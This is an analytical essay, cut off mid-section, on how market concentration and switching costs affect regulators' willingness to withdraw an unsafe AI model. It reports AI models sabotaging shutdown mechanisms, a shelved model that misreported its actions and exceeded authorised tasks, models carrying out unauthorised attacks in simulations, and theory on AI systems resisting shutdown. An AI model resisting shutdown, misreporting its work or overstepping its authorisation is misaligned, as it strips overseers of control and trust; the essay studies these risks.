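# Relying on one AI model or several, and what it does to the option of shutting a model down

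## What it means to depend on one AI model

Many organisations now do part of their daily work with AI models that another company runs. A hospital drafts clinical notes with one, a bank sorts suspicious payments, and a software firm writes and checks code. They reach the model over the internet and pay for what they use, but don't hold a copy of it. The company that offers this access is their provider, whether or not it trained the model.

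Imagine a regulator has good but not conclusive evidence that a widely used model is unsafe. Perhaps the model sometimes follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the documents it reads. A hospital uses this model to write notes, a bank uses it to check payments, and a software firm uses it to write code. If the regulator orders the provider to switch the model off, nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, but all this work stops the same morning. If the regulator waits for better evidence, the work continues, but so does the danger. Much depends on whether anything else can take over the work, which has to be arranged before the shutdown. Would relying on several models instead of one leave the regulator freer to act?

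### Version, provider, or AI as such

The hospital's dependence could be of three kinds, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

A customer may depend on a particular version of a model. Providers release new versions every few months, but customers who have tested one and fitted their software to it often keep using it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, only 46 per cent of the OpenAI customers among them used OpenAI's newest models, and many firms kept older ones that worked well enough. If the regulator's evidence concerns a single version, the customer may be able to switch to an earlier or later one from the same provider, probably under the same contract.

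A hospital may depend on one provider for all its models. If a flaw comes from the way the company trains all its models, or a government bars the company, the hospital loses every version at once and needs a different supplier, a new contract and a new security review. Software built around one company's tools makes switching harder. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of firms that build agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision. Of the 75 firms with OpenAI's agent tools somewhere in their systems, 52 had made those tools their main platform.

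The hospital may instead depend on advanced AI in general. It could hold contracts with five providers and still employ nobody who can do the work without a model. Having more suppliers doesn't help if the reason for withdrawal applies to all of them. Direct measurements of this kind of dependence are hard to find, but there are hints. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly report on business spending, reports that agents now account for 80 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter is only one channel, as the firm concedes, and its customers are developers, not hospitals. Still, when an agent stops, there may be nobody already working on the task who can finish it by hand.

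### An outage is not a withdrawal

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update that made them crash and left them unable to restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than one per cent of all those running Windows. Airlines still cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures, because a great deal of other work depended on those machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians then spent days repairing computers, many of them by hand.

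Nobody wanted that outage or argued about whether to end it, and customers only had to manage until the repair. A withdrawal, by contrast, is a decision by a provider, customer or government to take a working model out of use, and the model may never come back.

The chance of an outage doesn't depend on how much disruption it would cause, but a withdrawal happens only if somebody orders it, and that person can anticipate the disruption. The expected disruption therefore helps set the withdrawal threshold, the probability of serious harm above which withdrawing the model is worth the disruption. A good record of surviving outages is also weak evidence of readiness for a withdrawal, which can last much longer. For example, a hospital can get through an afternoon by letting paperwork pile up, but it can't do that for a year.

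### Where the idea of monoculture comes from

A field of work is a monoculture when most of its AI users depend on the same model, or on models so alike that they share faults. The word comes from farming, where planting a single crop variety makes sowing and harvesting cheap but means one disease can ruin the crop everywhere. In 1970, most American maize carried the same inherited trait, which happened to make it vulnerable to a new strain of leaf blight, and the country lost about 15 per cent of its crop.

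Security researchers applied the comparison to software. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) claimed that Microsoft's dominance endangered society because nearly all personal computers had the same weaknesses. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Their paper is a polemic, and the trade association that published it had already urged American and European authorities to act on software monopolies. But its distinction between random faults and shared weaknesses still holds. Spare copies protect against random faults because one machine can take over when another breaks, but protecting against a weakness that every copy has requires machines of a different kind.

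The researchers also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, and that common standards should let users move between systems. They noticed that operators of critical infrastructure often left known security holes open, because they needed reliability too much to patch casually. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch that would have stopped it was six months old. This is close to the regulator's problem, since the most dependent users were among the least able to pause for a safety fix.

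CrowdStrike's failure supports the warning. The faulty software ran on a tiny share of the world's computers, far below the proposed limit of one half, but the damage spread across whole industries. Market share is therefore a rough guide to how much disruption a product's failure will cause.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the idea to decision-making software in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They proved that, under certain conditions, firms that all use the same hiring algorithm can make worse hires overall than firms that evaluate candidates separately, even when the algorithm is more accurate.

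Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Critics often complain that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because its rankings lead directly to the outcomes.

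If everyone uses the same model, one repair works everywhere, which is some reason to prefer one model to several. But this assumes that somebody knows how to repair the model, and the regulator's hardest case is the one where nobody does yet. Hedden and Raghavan examine objections about exclusion, people gaming the system and lost information, but their defence of monoculture doesn't settle what happens when someone has to switch the shared algorithm off.

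The usual reference for general-purpose AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. It says that "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure", because a few models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can affect all these sectors at once. The same passage notes that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations, as *CyberInsecurity* had already observed about patches. For banking, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes how choices that are reasonable for each firm create a weakness they all share.

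### How concentrated the market is

The most quoted figures come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Its November 2026 report estimates each company's share of business spending on model APIs, the connections through which a customer's software calls a model. Anthropic's share is 55 per cent, OpenAI's 31 and Google's 9. In the previous edition, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated these shares at 40, 27 and 21 per cent. They asked 495 American decision-makers what share of their AI work went to each model, weighted the answers by business size, and compared the results with public financial figures where they could.

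A rival series, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, instead puts OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of spending. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so in both series the leading company is one that the survey's publisher has invested in. This may not be bias, because the a16z survey is older and covers only very large companies, and Anthropic has grown quickly since. Still, neither series should be treated as settling which company leads.

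For the question of withdrawal, the name of the leader matters less than the shape of the market. Economists often measure that shape with the Herfindahl index: take each firm's share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. For Menlo's latest figures the sum is

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067.

The remaining 5 per cent of the market can add at most 25 points, and only if one firm holds all of it. The table shows the same calculation for the earlier figures and for the shares that a16z's respondents expected for 2026.

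| Source of the shares | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 to 4,092 |
| a16z's survey, in The Decoder, expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 3,457 to 3,578 |

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and all three rows are well above that. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. On Menlo's figures, that number fell from about three and a half to about two and a half in a year. On both investors' figures, the leading provider also receives more than half of the spending. If spending were the right measure, that share would already exceed the limit Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems in critical industries.

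Spending may not be the right measure of how concentrated the market is. Menlo Ventures finds that open-source models, which customers can download and run themselves, account for 4 per cent of spending but 19 per cent of the work, because they are so cheap. Counting dollars therefore makes the market look more concentrated than counting work would. Marshall instead asked 162 firms to name their main agent platform, and 33 per cent named OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic, so no provider came near half.

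Many businesses that pay for AI already have accounts with two providers, which market shares don't show. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, mostly in the United States. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, while only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI at all. The first two figures add up to 85.4, so at least 28.6 per cent of the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies. Payment data can't show whether a business's second provider could do the work of its first. Kharazian also finds that 1 per cent of businesses bring in 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue, so losing either provider would probably affect some businesses much more than others.

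Insurers have started to worry about the same concentration. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 80 per cent of deployments rely on three providers, so one defect could lead many customers to file claims at once. They cite that percentage from another source, so it doesn't independently confirm the investors' surveys.

The Herfindahl index also counts two providers as separate even if their models fail in the same way, and its score is the same whether customers can switch in an hour or in a year. The regulator needs to know a model's substitutability, meaning how much of its useful work something else can take over and how soon. A regulator could be freer to shut down a model in a concentrated market where customers can switch easily than in a fragmented one where no customer can.

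### The claim, and the doubts about it

The claim has two parts. The first is that concentration makes withdrawing a model more disruptive, because more work stops at once and the remaining providers have less spare capacity to absorb it, so people who could order a withdrawal may hesitate even when they have good reason to act. The second is that rules requiring users and providers to keep working alternatives ready (enforced substitutability) reduce that disruption and make a withdrawal easier to order. The first part seems plausible, though the CrowdStrike case shows that market share alone doesn't determine the size of the loss. The second part needs more evidence because it is about what people will do under pressure.

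The alternatives may be no safer. Bengio and colleagues point out that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways, and researchers have begun to measure how often models make the same mistakes. If a substitute has the same flaw as the model it would replace, the regulator has to withdraw both.

Keeping a fallback model also means paying for idle computing power, a second contract, and regular tests, even though the fallback may never be used. A hospital with a tight budget could reasonably prefer to spend that money on nurses.

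Having several interchangeable providers would make it easier to withdraw any single model, but could make it harder to carry out a general shutdown, in which all advanced models of a kind go out of use at the same time. A hospital that trusts some model will always be available has less reason to keep staff who can manage without one.

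## How the cost of withdrawal decides whether a model is shut down

A regulator with good but inconclusive evidence has to compare two losses. If the model stays in service, there is a probability p that it does serious harm, and that harm would cost H. If the regulator withdraws the model, its users and provider lose C, whether or not it was dangerous. Withdrawal pays, on average, when the expected harm is larger than the cost:

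pH > C.

Dividing both sides by H gives the withdrawal threshold, p* = C/H. If the cost of withdrawal is a tenth of the harm, withdrawal makes sense once the probability of harm exceeds 10 per cent. Below that, a regulator who wants to minimise the average loss leaves the model running, even if the danger is real.

The rule assumes that withdrawing the model removes all the danger. If it removes only half, perhaps because attackers can exploit the same flaw in another model, the threshold doubles. The rule also adds up every loss in dollars, which is awkward when some losses are delayed operations.

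### What the cost consists of

Suppose a model produces work worth v a day and the withdrawal lasts T days. A substitute starts after s days, delivers a share q of the model's value, and costs m to adopt. Users lose everything until the substitute starts, and only its shortfall after that:

C = vs + v(1 − q)(T − s) + m.

In an invented example, a service is worth $10 million a day, the withdrawal lasts 30 days, and the harm would cost $1 billion. With no substitute, the cost of withdrawal, C, is $300 million and the threshold is 30 per cent. If a substitute starts after 5 days, delivers 90 per cent of the value and costs $20 million to adopt, users lose $50 million in the first 5 days and $25 million over the next 25. Including the cost of adoption, C is then $95 million and the threshold is 9.5 per cent.

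The regulator keeps the model in service if it thinks the probability of harm is 5 per cent and withdraws it at 50 per cent, with or without the substitute. The substitute changes the decision only when the probability is between 9.5 and 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, the expected harm is $200 million, which is less than the $300 million loss from withdrawing the model without a substitute but well above the $95 million loss with one.

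The table shows what happens to the same invented example when one feature of the substitute improves.

| Substitute | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 30% |
| Starts after 5 days, 90% of the value, $20 million to adopt | $95 million | 9.5% |
| The same, but free to adopt | $75 million | 7.5% |
| The same, but with 100% of the value | $70 million | 7% |
| The same, but starts after 1 day | $59 million | 5.9% |

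Starting sooner helps most here. Even a substitute with 80 per cent of the value would be better than the original substitute if it started after a day, because C would be $88 million. Quality matters more in a longer withdrawal. Over 100 days, a perfect substitute that starts after 5 days costs users $70 million, while one with 90 per cent of the value that starts after a day costs them $129 million.

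The length of the withdrawal also matters a great deal when there is no substitute. After 100 days C reaches $1 billion, as much as the harm, so even certain harm would barely justify switching the model off. With the original substitute, a 100-day withdrawal costs $165 million and the threshold is 16.5 per cent. If the withdrawal lasts less than about a week, however, users would do better to wait than to pay to move to the substitute.

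Real values of v are hard to find. A provider's revenue is a poor estimate of v because customers often value a service at more than they pay for it.

### Pausing to find out more

So far we have assumed that the regulator cannot reverse its decision. In practice, a regulator can often switch a model off, investigate, and switch it back on. Economists have worked out what this flexibility is worth.

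In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later, when people know more about what each use is worth. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

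Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods. The benefits in the second period depend on something unknown, θ, which everyone learns when that period begins. Call the second-period benefit B(1, θ) if the land is developed and B(0, θ) if it isn't. An owner who develops at once gets B(1, θ), however θ turns out. An owner who waits can choose the larger of the two. The value of being able to wait and learn is

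E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

where E stands for the average over all possible values of θ. The first term is the average benefit when the owner learns θ and then chooses. The second is the best average available to an owner who has to choose first. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived the same quantity in a different way in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They consider a firm deciding whether to build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises. Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent. He also points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. A pause during which nobody investigates therefore only loses work.

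In the invented example, suppose the probability of harm is 20 per cent, there is no substitute, and investigators need 5 days to establish whether the model is dangerous. Withdrawing the model for the full 30 days costs $300 million, while leaving it running has an expected harm of $200 million. Pausing it for 5 days costs $50 million, with a 20 per cent chance that the investigators find a danger and the model stays off for another 25 days, costing a further $250 million. The average cost of the pause is therefore $50 million + 0.2 × $250 million = $100 million, less than either alternative.

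But the investigators may be able to do their work while the model is running. If the danger is spread evenly over the 30 days, keeping the model in service for 5 more days adds about $33 million of expected harm, less than the $50 million that the pause costs. So pausing is worth it only if the danger is greatest at the start, say because attackers already know about the flaw, or if nobody can investigate properly until the model is off. A fallback that starts immediately can make the pause worth it even when the danger is evenly spread. If it provides 90 per cent of the value and costs the same $20 million to adopt, it cuts the cost of a 5-day pause to $25 million, which is less than the $33 million of expected harm.

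Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours preservation because only development is permanent. With an AI model, both leaving it running and shutting it down can have permanent effects. A running model may cause a disaster that can't be undone, but a small provider whose model is off for months may lose its customers and go bankrupt. The theory therefore supports short pauses with an investigation, rather than caution in general.

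### Before release and after

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

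Over time, p becomes clearer, but C grows. If the hypothetical service was worth only $1 million a day when it launched, withdrawing it for 30 days would have cost $30 million then, and the threshold would have been 3 per cent instead of 30.

That comparison keeps H fixed at $1 billion, but H sometimes grows with the number of users. If a model harms its users one at a time, for instance with bad medical advice, ten times as many users means roughly ten times the harm, and the threshold stays the same. Collingridge's dilemma is worse for harms that a single user could cause, such as an attack on a power grid. It eases if rivals improve, because better substitutes bring C back down.

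In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to withdraw a model before its release, when withdrawal is still easy. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model didn't always disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

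Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

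No customer was using GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved it, so this wasn't a withdrawal and nobody had to find a replacement. Customers also had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched only weeks before. The cost of shelving, C, was about as low as it could be. OpenAI gave up some revenue and perhaps some ground to its competitors, but C excludes the money spent on training, which OpenAI couldn't recover whatever it decided. Fairly modest evidence of danger was therefore enough to make shelving worthwhile.

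GPT-6 Astra stayed in service, although Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The contrast with GPT-6.1 may not reflect Collingridge's dilemma, because the two models had different faults and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that month after its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. We don't know what OpenAI would have done if it had found GPT-6.1's faults a month after release.

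### When a threat to withdraw is believable

A regulator's power to withdraw models could also make developers more careful, in which case the regulator would seldom have to use it. But this works only if developers believe the regulator would actually withdraw a model.

Suppose the developer of the invented service could save $40 million by skipping some safety work, but this would raise the probability of harm from almost nothing to 20 per cent, and the regulator would find out. Without a substitute, a withdrawal costs $300 million and prevents an expected harm of $200 million, so the regulator will probably complain, negotiate, and leave the model in service. The developer can predict this, so it skips the work and keeps the $40 million. With the substitute, a withdrawal costs $95 million, so the regulator has good reason to carry out a threat to withdraw the model. If the developer would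 lose more than $40 million from 30 days out of service, it does the safety work and no withdrawal is needed.

Banking regulators have struggled with the same problem for decades. In 1984 the American authorities rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, then told Congress that the 11 largest banks could not be allowed to fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in a 1990 paper that shares in the banks thought to be covered rose in response. Lenders to a bank that is too big to fail have less reason to worry about the risks it takes, so the bank can borrow cheaply and take more risks.

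After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made large banks write plans for their own failure, so that a bank could close while payments and other essential services continued. Requiring a fallback for an AI model is similar. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had such a plan ready, but they feared that carrying it out would spread the crisis. They instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees. A planned fallback may therefore do little to make the threat of shutting down a model credible if officials are afraid to rely on it.

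Regulators may be even more tempted to be lenient with AI than with banks, because rescuing a bank puts public money at risk and attracts publicity, while leaving a suspect model in service requires no announcement. Regulators can also take milder measures than withdrawal, such as fining a developer or restricting a dangerous feature, and developers may believe those threats even when they don't believe the threat of withdrawal.

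People may not withdraw a model even when they would lose little by doing so. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites an aviation study of unstable landing approaches. Pilots are supposed to break off and try again, which uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of cases. The formula describes what a careful decision-maker should do, but people under pressure often do something else.

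Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the models classified what was missing as either legal authority or technical capacity. This suggests that cost is often not the first obstacle, although these categories would tend to miss cases where officials had both but hesitated because of the disruption a shutdown would cause.

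### AI systems that anticipate a shutdown

The reasoning about developers may also apply to AI systems that can predict how their overseers will react. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw on the economics of law enforcement, in which an offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. They argue that the same logic applies when AI agents work together. For example, an agent that solves problems may benefit from giving a persuasive but wrong answer.

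*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that can disable its off switch before a person presses it. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision to press it is evidence that the robot's plan is bad. Dependence weakens this argument. When people keep a robot running because they can't do without it, leaving it on is poor evidence that they approve of its plan.

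In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) work out the best strategy for a future AI system that is at least as capable as people and has different goals from ours, given what it can rationally expect humans to do. Under present law, the company that owns the system will want to turn it off or reprogram it as soon as its goals turn out to be somewhat wrong. The system therefore expects to be shut down anyway, so threatening it with further penalties achieves little. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that people who expect a misaligned system to turn on them will try to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein call the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking although both would be better off at peace.

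Deterrence needs both a believable threat to shut down a system that misbehaves and a believable promise to leave a well-behaved one running. Here the threat is believable but the promise is not, whereas with banks nobody believed the threat. Goldstein also argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AI are especially likely to face such commitment problems and to misjudge what each side can do.

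Salib and Goldstein propose letting these systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that trade would give both sides something to lose from a conflict. In their model, peace depends partly on humans losing something valuable if they shut the AI down. This is in tension with the case for substitutes, because a good substitute makes that loss smaller. For today's commercial models, a smaller loss is an advantage, because the regulator should be free to act. But if a system is able to resist, a smaller loss could give it a reason to resist sooner.

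*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of control that happens without any AI plotting against its overseers. In this account, companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to those that don't, and people stop learning skills that AI will soon take over. States funded by taxes on AI profits need their citizens less, so they have less reason to protect them. In terms of the threshold, C rises because fewer people can do the work without AI, while those in charge have less reason to care about H. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why interrupting it would get harder, but a few successful withdrawals would be evidence against their account.

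Some experimental evidence suggests that current models interfere with shutdown. Perez describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. In another group's more realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent. Neither result shows that a model behaves worse when it has evidence that its overseers depend on it. That idea rests on theory for now, though an experiment could test it by varying the evidence the model is given.

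### If the harm would be catastrophic

If H in the invented example is $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.03 per cent without a substitute and 0.0095 per cent with one. If the harm is human extinction, almost any cost of withdrawal seems justified. Perhaps a regulator facing dangers on this scale should ignore C and withdraw the model on the slightest suspicion, in which case there would be little reason to bother with substitutes.

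One answer is that nobody can measure such small probabilities. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated about a 19 per cent chance that humans will lose control of future advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly bad. But that estimate covers future systems in general, and applying it to each model separately would justify withdrawing all of them.

However, uncertainty about p doesn't by itself make C important. A regulator might think p could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 per cent, with each power of ten equally likely. The average is then about 0.14 per cent, mostly because of the high end of the range. That is above both thresholds, so by strict arithmetic the regulator would withdraw the model with or without a substitute.

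Regulators have to defend their estimates to ministers, courts and the company concerned, and an average of guesses will convince few of them. When the American government forced Claude Fable 5 out of service in June 2026, Anthropic disputed the evidence and, according to Perez, argued that no harm had been shown. It's reasonable to expect less resistance of this kind when a withdrawal costs less, though this hasn't been properly tested.

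A stronger answer is that the person deciding usually bears a different share of the cost than of the harm. If those shares are a and b respectively, the threshold for acting becomes aC/(bH). A company that bears half the cost of withdrawing its model but only a hundredth of the harm has a threshold 50 times society's. With H at $1 trillion, the company's threshold is 1.5 per cent without a substitute and just under 0.5 per cent with one. The estimated probability of harm might plausibly reach these levels, so a substitute could change the company's decision even though society's threshold is tiny.

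Lawsuits don't fully correct this imbalance. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in scenarios where no court could enforce payment, since nobody can sue after human extinction. Officials have a related problem, because voters notice when a hospital's software stops working but not when a disaster is avoided. Substitute models reduce the cost of withdrawal, but they don't make anyone answer for the harm.

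If p is 0.1 per cent and H is $1 trillion, withdrawal is worthwhile under the formula, even though 999 out of 1,000 such withdrawals will be false alarms. Preventing one catastrophe this way costs an average of $300 billion without substitutes and $95 billion with them. Both figures are well below the $1 trillion loss avoided, but customers who have been through dozens of unnecessary shutdowns will lobby against the next one or find ways around it. They will tolerate more shutdowns if each does little damage. Perez likewise wants the law to consider both the risk of stopping too much and the risk of stopping too little.

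Finally, C may be catastrophic too. Perez compares AI systems with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. If a model helps run a power grid or a country's drug supply, switching it off without a replacement could kill people. The ratio C/H is then no longer close to zero, even for a very large H, and the decision depends heavily on how soon a replacement can take over.

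## What makes a model hard to replace

Suppose a bank uses an agent to review loan files. The agent reads the application, looks up the applicant's accounts in the bank's software, checks the figures against the lending rules, and drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. If the provider withdraws the underlying model, the bank faces a switching cost, which is everything it must spend or lose to get the agent working on another model. In the formula for the cost of withdrawal, the work of switching largely determines how soon the substitute starts (s), how much of the value it delivers (q), and what it costs to adopt (m).

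The bank may have to change nine things. Nobody seems to have timed all nine in one organisation, so the repair times below are rough estimates that draw on the studies in this section where possible.

| Component | What breaks | How the bank notices | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | The software calls a model that no longer exists, or sends settings the new one rejects | Error messages, or blank results | Hours to days |
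| Prompts | The new model interprets the old instructions differently | Wrong or missing details in some files | Days to months |
| Tool-calling format | Requests to look up an account don't fit what the bank's software expects | Failed look-ups | Days to weeks |
| Fine-tuned version | The extra training doesn't carry over | The agent stops following the bank's special rules | Weeks to months |
| Stored memory | The new model uses saved notes differently, or can't use them | Similar customers get different treatment | Hours for plain text, otherwise weeks |
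| Test suite | Pass marks and automatic graders fit the old model | False alarms and missed errors | Days to weeks |
| Security approval | The approval covers only the old model | Nothing fails, but staff may not switch the new model on | Weeks to months |
| Contract | Terms on price, liability and data don't cover the new provider | The same | Weeks to months |
| Staff habits | Officers know where the old model tends to go wrong, but not the new one | Officers check the wrong things | Months |

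### Repairing the software

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for public records of changes that moved applications away from retired models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers added a median of 6 lines of code if the application only sent prompts, 63 if it used tools, 155 if it searched stored documents, and 693 if it ran on a fine-tuned model, though there were only 62 such cases. The loan agent would fall somewhere in the middle of this range.

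A fix of only a few lines can still take months to arrive. Kim estimates that 82 per cent of genuine moves came after the model had shut down. Of these late moves, only 9 per cent came within a week of the shutdown and 55 per cent within three months. Many of these applications may not have been in active use, since human coders classed just 40 per cent of the late moves as repairs to a live service. A bank would notice the failure sooner than a hobbyist, but it would also need more people to approve the fix.

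The software usually showed an error message, but in about 8 per cent of cases it hid the error and returned something that looked like an answer. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. If a loan agent failed by referring every file to an officer, it might seem merely cautious for weeks.

Some developers use a routing layer, software that lets an application reach several models through one interface. Only 3 per cent of the moves Kim studied involved an application that already had one, and 70 per cent of those moves still came after the shutdown. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller, but the median was 20 added lines with a layer and 8 without, which doesn't clearly support that conclusion. Perhaps more complicated applications are more likely to have a layer.

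The length of notice made a much clearer difference. OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing its Assistants API, and 13 per cent of moves came late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirements, and 89 per cent came late. A regulator who withdraws a dangerous model may give no notice.

### How far prompts carry over

A prompt contains the instructions that tell the model how to do its job, and developers adjust the wording until it works on the model they have. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured what happens when the model changes but the prompt doesn't. They compare the new model's score using the old prompt with its score using the best prompt for that model. This shows how much a rewrite could gain, but a bank facing a withdrawal also needs to know how the new model compares with the one it has lost. If A(M, p) is the score of model M with prompt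 p, the two quantities are

change on the first day = A(new, old prompt) − A(old, old prompt)

gain from repair = A(new, new prompt) − A(new, old prompt).

The table gives both for two programming tests. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt, and the last column shows scores after Wang and colleagues' own method adapted the prompts.

| Test | Move from GPT-4o to | GPT-4o | New model, old prompt | New model, adapted prompt |
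|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | o3 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| Contest problems (CodeContests) | o3 | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Contest problems (CodeContests) | Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

In an emergency, the choice of substitute may matter more than the wording of the prompt, though the models tested are now old. On both tests, the stronger o3 beat GPT-4o even when it used GPT-4o's prompt. Switching to Llama lowered the score on short programs by 22 points, and adapting the prompt recovered only half of that.

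Rewriting prompts for a new model can take a lot of work for a modest gain. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 128,000 Amazon product records, from which a model had to extract details such as colour and size. Adapting the prompt automatically raised the F1 score, which balances missed details against wrong ones, by 0.5 to 1.5 points out of 100 over reusing the old prompt on the same text. The paper reports that adapting a prompt by hand takes about 60 person-days per model, while automated adaptation takes 2, with results ready in one to six days, not counting outside review. The 60-day figure is the same for all five models listed, so it's probably an estimate. The task description carried over well, but output formats and each provider's conventions needed work.

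A small drop in the average can also hide serious errors. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns questions about business data into database queries. Its old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. In one failure, the model treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. A loan agent that made the same mistake about late payments would be worse than a 98 per cent pass rate suggests. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months, and later ones a couple of weeks.

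Several other experiments tested whether a prompt tuned for one model beats an ordinary prompt on another. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which covers 11 models, prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports improvements in 31 of 49 pairings and losses in 16. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five others. The average effect is small, but a bank can't tell in advance whether its tuned prompt will help or hurt on a new model.

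### Agents, fine-tuning and memory

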